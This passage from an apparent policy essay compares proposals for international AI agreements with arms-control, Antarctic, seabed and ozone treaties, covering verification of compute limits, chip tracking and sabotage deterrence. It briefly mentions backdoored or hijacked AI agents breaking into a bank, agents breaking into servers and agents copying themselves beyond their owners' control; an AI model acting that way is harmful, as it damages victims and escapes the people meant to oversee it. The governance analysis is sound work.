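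As a buyer, Barbados could act much sooner. Its government could drop the supplier on suspicion, as the Pentagon did, or refuse the model before import if a treaty required its consent, as the one on modified organisms does. Its financial regulator could require banks to have a person approve every large transfer to a new account. That would limit the loss whether the cause was a planted function, a hijacked agent or a mistake.

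## Nuclear, chemical and biological arms control: agreements with and without inspection

If two governments agree to limit their own AI development, each needs to know whether the other is cheating. Arms control negotiators have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Nearly every state has joined the three main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear and chemical treaties rely on inspectors, but the biological treaty has none.

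### Counting uranium

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and in return may have civil nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them.

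The IAEA checks that states are keeping the bargain by tracking their nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it times its inspections to detect a loss of that size before anyone could build one. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities.

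An audit of declared material cannot detect material that a state never declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret enrichment programme. Part of it was in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA had been visiting regularly. A year later the agency found that North Korea had diverted plutonium from a declared reactor and hidden this whenever inspectors were present, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021).

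The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can reveal enrichment. But the protocol is voluntary, and enforcing it is up to states, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015) points out.

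Even with these powers, verification is slow. At the end of 2024, 137 states had a protocol in force, but the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still checking whether they had undeclared material.

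### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members. They had to declare their stocks and weapons plants and destroy them while inspectors watched. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

Enforcing the ban is harder because industry uses many of the same chemicals. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ink solvent but is also used to make mustard gas. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Companies that handle more than a set amount must declare it, and inspectors visit some of their plants. Most chemical manufacturers tolerate the visits because the industry helped work out the rules and companies can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection.

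The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The accused state may limit what inspectors see but cannot refuse the visit. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, despite many suspicions of cheating. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Investigators later held its air force responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Governments probably hold back because a request can reveal their intelligence, a visit that finds nothing would publicly clear the accused, and the accused could demand an inspection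 in return. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but nobody knows how well the procedure would work.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and no compulsory declarations. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to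 Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

In 1995, negotiators began work on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The talks collapsed, and states have not agreed on a protocol since.

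The American objection had some merit. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or anthrax, staff can sterilise it within hours, and a laboratory can regrow a whole stock from one vial. Nuclear inspectors can track a scarce material, and chemical inspectors can visit large plants whose owners tolerate them, but biological inspectors would have had neither advantage.

A finished AI model is as easy to multiply as a germ culture, but training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes a lot of specialised equipment. The thousands of specialised chips required come from very few factories and use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would have more to follow during training than afterwards.

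### How inspectors could check a limit on training

A limit on training usually means a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10^15 operations a second. A run of 10^24 would therefore occupy 390 such chips for a month at full speed, or about 11,700 chip-days. (Real runs are slower.)

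Two reports examine how one government could check that another is keeping to such a limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers the main verification tasks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle detect cheating even if the others failed.

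Inspectors would first need to find the chips. Each government would declare its chips and their locations, and inspectors would compare the list with sales records, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. New chips would be added to the list at the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because several small sites can train one model together over a network. Servers in known places could also estimate roughly how far away a chip is by timing its replies, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake them.

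Inspectors would then exclude the sites that are too small to matter. This would reduce their work less than one might expect, because a determined government could spread a forbidden run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

At the remaining sites, inspectors have to establish what the chips have been doing. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would try to show that too little unexplained chip time was left for a forbidden run. This is much harder with a low limit on computation. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s submits its log for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. If inspectors can confirm 95% of it, the other 45,000 chip-days are still enough for almost four runs of 10^24 operations. Inspectors would have to confirm nearly 99% to rule out even one. If the limit were 100 times higher, the whole data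 centre could not reach it in 90 days.

Inspectors could test the log by repeating parts of a declared job on a small computer cluster that both governments trust and checking whether the results match. They could also use power meters to estimate the total work the chips had done, and taps on the network cables to see what data the chips had exchanged. Security features inside the chips could record the work directly, but China would have to trust features that an American company had designed.

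Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still run a chatbot but could hardly take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because inspectors would not need to see any code.

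The remaining checks depend on people. Inspectors could interview engineers, governments could protect whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies would continue spying as they do now. Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal, but it came more than 15 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Baker and colleagues say that the value of such programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

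Governments could begin interviews, whistleblower programmes and physical inspections with little preparation, but most of the technical methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the monitoring devices, whether inside or outside the chips, until engineers have made substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside existing chips and monitor them, might take less than two years to design and test.

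Both reports are fairly optimistic, and Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with more physical access can often do without the missing technology. That may be true, but such checks would be more intrusive, because data centres hold customers' records, military work and models that are very expensive to train. The United States rejected the biological protocol partly to protect such secrets, and AI companies would have more to lose from inspection than most drug companies did.

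### What the checks would miss

Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for months. Smaller runs would go undetected, and they become more powerful every year as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which 16 H100s could do in three days.

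Governments could keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel should do this regularly, using standard tests to measure how capable a system can now be built with a given amount of computing. But each reduction would bring more and smaller machines under inspection, eventually including ordinary consumer hardware.

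Inspectors also cannot monitor how people use an existing model once somebody has published its weights, because they would have to know where every copy is running. They could know this for a model that never leaves its developer's data centres.

A limit on training leaves a larger gap for a country worried about cross-border harm, because it controls what models can do, while harm also depends on how people use them. The agent that breaks into the bank in Barbados could run on a model well under any limit, and so could medical software that misdiagnoses patients abroad. A limit might keep the worst possible accident from getting worse, and logs from an inspected data centre might help the bank trace its loss, but Barbados would still need rules on testing, warning and compensation.

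### The nuclear comparison and its critics

People who want AI treaties often model them on nuclear treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and lists the main objections to the comparison. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses throughout the economy. It is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, it changes fast, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

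The objection that AI has many uses is strong, although uranium has civil uses too. The reactor at Bushehr in Iran runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, and a weapon normally needs about 90%, so inspectors can measure how close a stock is to bomb material. AI has no comparable measure. A model that can repair a bank's software can use the same skill to break into it, and the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do.

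Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare inspecting AI systems with inspecting missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable way to detect that an AI system will do harm. They are right about models, but their argument does not apply to counting chips or metering electricity, which are also physical measurements.

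The speed of AI development may be the hardest problem to overcome. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme and the Additional Protocol, and many states took much longer to accept it. An AI treaty that took as long to fix would be useless for much of that time. The treaty would have to allow changes to its technical limits without a new round of ratification, and governments would have to trust whoever made those changes.

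Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because failures are instructive too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union refused. According to one study Hatz reviews, it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Similarly, if an AI treaty banned new large training runs but let companies keep their existing models, China might object that the Americans had kept the best ones.

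### A complete draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. The draft is meant to prevent that, so it is much stricter than a treaty on accidents or hacking would need to be.

The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for any above 10^22. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and agree in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be limited to 10^23 operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to gather and register such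 clusters and would update the register every 90 days.

Because better methods would undermine these limits, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways to train models outside monitored facilities. Medical and other specialised AI would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But much of this research is now published, and a government would have to punish people for publishing mathematics and code. The draft's best precedent is American law on nuclear secrets, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law can apply to private citizens' own ideas.

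The United States and China would initially be the only members of the draft's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Other states could comment on amendments, but the council could adopt them without those states' consent. Barbados would be accepting rules that two other governments could rewrite, and it would not get the clear exchange of promises that the NPT offers to states without nuclear weapons.

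The veto also weakens the draft's challenge inspections. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of a large council. The draft partly compensates for the veto by letting both powers keep using their own intelligence services and giving them all the information that the treaty's technical body collects.

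Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it would be awkward to include in an AI agreement because most states do not recognise it. Its nuclear inspections are a useful precedent. Although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that also includes the United States.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty, and they outline stages that could lead to it. In one early step, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks and hospitals. This promise is more relevant to everyday cross-border harm than anything in the main text, and it would not require either country to give up any chips.

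### Leaving an agreement

Arms control treaties usually allow states to withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect, and left in 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Some governments still regard the withdrawal as invalid, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

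*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit rules of eight treaty regimes, including those on nuclear and biological weapons. None specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the restrictions can end. Most let a state leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

An AI treaty needs a better way to decide when its restrictions end, because they would be costly and many supporters want them to be temporary. An expiry date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. A panel of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments may not want to let it decide. The treaty could also end after a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could stage an accident. Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation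 works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments cannot agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice, so that it could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and a state would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters before leaving. Finke's rule would be easier for states to accept, but it would let a departing state keep its chips. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three hours at full speed, or one a thousand times larger in about four months.

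A government is unlikely to hand over its chips when it believes its supreme interests require them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These methods would make cheating and withdrawal equally difficult, but they would also let a rival shut down a country's hospitals and banks if these depended on the same chips.

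### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that governments would keep a treaty that nobody can verify or enforce. They think deterrence is more realistic. If one country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or one it might lose control of, they expect its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no country would try to build one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation between the major powers.

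A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage the training, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a project's code and report only whether it complied.

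This plan's advantage is that it needs no treaty or trust. Governments already hack each other, and a large data centre is hard to hide or protect. But such sabotage would often be illegal. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is at most an early step towards one. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor that Israel said would produce nuclear weapons.

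Covert hacking that only spoils a training run probably does not count as force, though some states would still regard it as a violation of their sovereignty. The saboteur could not easily justify it as a countermeasure, because countermeasures must respond to a breach of international law and no treaty forbids large training runs. The MIRI draft treaty would forbid them. It would also allow members to take "Protective Actions", including military strikes, and require members to promise not to retaliate. The draft extends the right to take these actions to cover states that never joined, but a treaty cannot remove the legal protection of a state that has not agreed to it.

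It is also unclear whether the threat would keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A government would also have to decide when to act. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack that it could see coming on radar. With AI, a government would have to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's unfinished model might do, and a breakthrough in methods might give no outward sign.

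Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI training is so unpredictable that sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault. For the same reason, a government whose most important project fails because of a software bug may wrongly believe that a rival attacked it.

Iran is the closest case to a test of whether threats and inspections can coexist. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 2026. The strikes did heavy damage, but the IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since then and cannot say what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the US president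 kept threatening further attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors long before anyone bombed it, and it may be using the threats as an excuse. China and the United States are also far more evenly matched in the harm they could do each other than Iran and its attackers are, which might make both more willing to let inspectors in. Still, the strikes left the IAEA knowing less than before. Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began in 2025, but they had to cancel. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

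## Antarctica, the seabed and the ozone layer

Iran can keep inspectors out because its nuclear sites are on its own territory. Governments have written different rules for the global commons, the areas and resources that no state controls alone, such as the high seas, the deep seabed and the ozone layer. Some scholars and officials want to treat AI as a global commons.

### Whether AI is a commons

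Creutzig, Denton, Hine and colleagues argue in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (2026) that the world should govern AI as a global commons. They think AI's social, environmental and safety risks worsen one another, so governments have to coordinate their rules on data, energy and compute. Gill (2021), now the UN's technology envoy, focused more on AI's benefits, which he thought could reach everybody if data and AI were treated as commons, while fragmented national efforts were missing opportunities. An older, related idea comes from René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. According to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), he regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind.

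Some writers use "commons" in a more local sense. In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) want communities to control AI systems. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a commons as a resource whose use is decided collectively by a group, a definition that frontier models clearly don't meet currently.

The main argument against the label is that AI models run in data centres, which stand on some state's territory and usually belong to a company. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth describes how states use export controls and bans on foreign platforms to take control of AI's inputs, which a handful of companies otherwise hold. China declared in 2010 that the internet was key national infrastructure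 under its sovereign jurisdiction, according to DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024), and it is unlikely to take a softer line on AI. A government can also close off access to AI models, which it could not lawfully do with the high seas. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline to comply, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

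The two camps are partly talking about different things. The factories that made ozone-destroying chemicals were also private property on national territory. Nobody needed to call the factories a commons, because the ozone layer was one. A frontier model is much more like the factory. What states share is the network that AI agents act on, and some of the risk. A developer whose agents occasionally break into servers keeps all the profit from them, while everyone with a server bears the danger. Economists would recognise that as a commons problem even though every agent has an owner. (The break-in at the bank in Barbados is closer to the Trail smelter, since one identifiable victim suffers the loss.)

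If AI models are labelled common property, other states can ask for a share of them and a say in running them, whereas labelling only the risk as common lets them ask for safety rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) explores the related but narrower idea of treating AI safety as a public good. Anyone can use a public good, such as a published test for unprompted hacking, without leaving less for others. Owners of models would lose much less by accepting this idea than by accepting common ownership, so states could probably agree on it more easily.

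### Antarctica: setting the quarrel aside

Twelve states signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later.

The Antarctic Treaty left the territorial claims unresolved. Under Article IV, joining does not require a state to give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. Setting the claims aside allowed the parties to agree on other matters, including bans on military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Soldiers may still work there in support of science.

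An AI treaty could borrow Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty almost unchanged. Governments that disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a legal duty could still set up a system for warning each other about AI incidents, if the agreement provided that joining it would not affect any state's position on that question.

The inspection rules are more permissive than any in nuclear or chemical arms control. Any "consultative" party can send its own nationals to inspect any station at any time, with complete freedom of access and without a council's approval. These parties are the original twelve members and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written by a former State Department official who led an American inspection, counts 60 inspections between 1961 and 2020. New Zealand carried out the first in 1963, at two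 American stations, and the United States inspected Soviet stations the next year. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, hoped the inspections would provide practice for arms control with Moscow.

In 2020 the official's team visited South Korean and Italian stations and one that China was building on Inexpressible Island. The team gave about 36 hours' notice as a courtesy. It found no weapons but urged China to complete an environmental evaluation, which China did the following year.

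The other monitoring tool, advance notice of expeditions and military equipment, works badly. CSIS reports that only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed their annual report in each of the ten years to 2023. China filed none between 2017 and 2022.

States could accept such openness because they had little on the continent to hide or lose. Nobody lived there permanently, and nobody was making money from the land. The parties later banned mining, also before anyone could have profited from it. They completed a treaty to regulate mining in 1988, but Australia and France turned against it, and the parties adopted the ban instead in 1991.

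Companies already depend on AI as a whole, but governments could still ban particular kinds of AI system before companies come to depend on them. For example, they could ban agents designed to copy themselves from server to server beyond their owners' control, which no respectable developer sells.

The Antarctic Treaty is a poor model for keeping rules up to date, because its consultative parties decide unanimously. In May 2026 China and Russia blocked a proposal to make emperor penguins a specially protected species, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). An overwhelming majority had supported it, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*, and the same meeting failed to admit Canada, Belarus and Turkey as consultative parties. The separate commission for the Southern Ocean has gone ten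 years without agreeing on new protected areas, Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) reports. If an AI treaty similarly reserved votes for states that do substantial AI research, Barbados would have more trouble getting a vote than Canada has had in Antarctica.

### The deep seabed: common heritage without the United States

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed making the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this into law in 1982. No state may claim any part of that seabed, and the International Seabed Authority manages its minerals on humanity's behalf. The Authority's area covers about 54% of the world's oceans, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026).

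President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 text, which placed heavy demands on mining companies. A company that wanted a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise. Companies also had to be ready to sell their technology to the Enterprise, which member states had to help finance. The Authority could limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

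By 1994 the Convention was about to enter into force with hardly any industrial states in it, so governments rewrote the mining rules in a separate agreement. They dropped the compulsory technology sales and the production limits and released member states from financing the Enterprise. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial states then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention.

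The United States claims the right, under its own 1980 law, to license its citizens to mine in international waters as a freedom of the high seas (Investing News Network, *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License*, 2026). Members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reply that nobody can acquire seabed minerals there except through the International Seabed Authority.

For decades the dispute made little practical difference, because nobody was mining. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for both international and American waters (Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had grown tired of waiting for the Authority, which still has no final rules for commercial mining. Its American subsidiary has applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres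 of the Pacific, up from roughly 25,000 in its first application (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). Conservation groups sued in September 2026, saying the US government had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

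The seabed negotiations are a discouraging precedent for declaring AI the common heritage of mankind. The demand to share mining technology helped persuade the United States to reject the treaty, even though nobody owned the seabed's minerals and no mine existed. Frontier AI models already belong to companies that have spent billions of dollars on them. The concessions of 1994 also failed to bring in the United States, whose membership mattered most, and once mining looked worthwhile, it moved to speed up permits under its own law. Antarctica's mining ban has not yet been tested by the prospect of worthwhile mining there.

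### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 a British team reported that the layer thinned severely over Antarctica every southern spring. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that NASA's satellites had also recorded the thinning, but automated quality checks had flagged the readings as errors.

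That year governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna, mainly for research and exchange of information. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits. Its first target was modest, halving CFC production and use by about the end of the century, but governments included an easy way to tighten it. The parties can meet to "adjust" the limits on chemicals already on the treaty's list, and the new limits normally bind every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. In 1990 they changed the 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

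This procedure would suit limits on AI training, which governments would have to keep lowering as methods improve. It is also fairer than the draft treaty under which only the United States and China could change the limits, because states such as Barbados would have a vote. However, adding a new chemical to the ozone treaty's list still takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty would have to start with a broad enough definition of the systems it covers, or states would have to ratify an amendment for each new kind of system.

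The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying the listed chemicals from non-members, then stop selling the chemicals to them, and later stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, this removed the competitive advantage of staying outside. A non-member could avoid the trade restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's targets. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances, joined in 1992, and fear of losing markets seems to have been an important reason.

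The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time and money. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. From 1990 a fund paid their extra costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. China and India joined after governments agreed to create the fund. Developing countries still had to make the cuts, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that rich and poor countries alike have binding commitments with dates and measurable targets.

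The Montreal Protocol has worked very well by the standards of international law. Every UN member has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The Climate Leadership Council's *Lessons for Climate Action* reports that scientists have recorded the first fall, of 0.75%, in the level of HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that first replaced many CFCs.

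In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, which meant someone was breaking the ban. The next year others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Air samples revealed the violation without anyone entering a factory, but no comparable sample would reveal a secret AI training run.

### Why it held, and whether AI is similar

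*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial arrangements that poorer countries could accept. It also helped that a few companies in a few countries made most of the CFCs and that the United States wanted the treaty.

AI has even fewer important producers, at least at the frontier, where the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing capacity. An agreement between those two would cover most of the problem for now. But the CFC producers were mostly allies, and no government thought that refrigerants would decide its place in the world. Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* cites a Stanford estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, and argues that neither country dares to slow down first. Users can also copy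 open-weight models and become producers themselves, which buyers of CFCs could not do.

The purpose of an AI treaty affects the comparison with CFCs most on the question of substitutes. A government that gives up the most capable models has nothing equally useful to replace them with, so a cap on training would be very unlike the CFC phase-out. The comparison holds better for accidents, because a well-tested agent can replace a careless one and do the same job at somewhat higher cost. Companies could make money selling well-tested agents, as chemical companies did selling new coolants. But the chemical companies had an easier choice, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer, while an AI developer's models are most of its business.

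When negotiators agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they did not yet have proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. *Lessons from Ozone* describes industry resistance as collapsing within two years of the hole's discovery, but in early March 1988, months after the treaty was signed, DuPont was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a large scientific review settled the matter, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. So governments can agree on a first step before the evidence is complete if they can tighten the rules afterwards.

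That is encouraging for AI, where the UN's scientific panel warned in July 2026 that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Break-ins by AI agents have now been documented. Still, scientists could measure the thickness of the ozone layer and work out how much a given cut in ozone-depleting chemicals would help, and nobody has a similar measurement for the danger from AI.

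American support is the condition that AI most clearly lacks. In the 1980s US producers such as DuPont came to favour an international limit, partly because they expected Congress to restrict them anyway and wanted foreign competitors under the same rules. Some AI executives now sound similar. At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards, AP reports. But Altman lacks the government support that DuPont had for a treaty. A US executive order that month rejected "overly burdensome regulation", according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026).

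### Market access as a substitute for trade limits

Other countries might make up for missing American support by setting conditions on access to their markets. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested requiring AI companies to agree first to the principles of the Paris Call, a French-led appeal on AI safety. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, dpa-AFX reports.

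Macron's condition would apply to companies, so an American developer could qualify even if the United States stayed out. That is an advantage over the ozone treaty's limits on non-member states. But agreeing to principles requires very little of a company, and the communiqué announcing the Call had no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The ozone treaty's treatment of non-members depended on what they did. A useful AI condition would likewise depend on what companies do, for example by requiring independent tests before release and prompt reports of break-ins.

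*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets depend on testing and independent audits. A developer could easily do without Barbados as a customer, so Barbados would have a better chance of getting its off switch as part of such a group.

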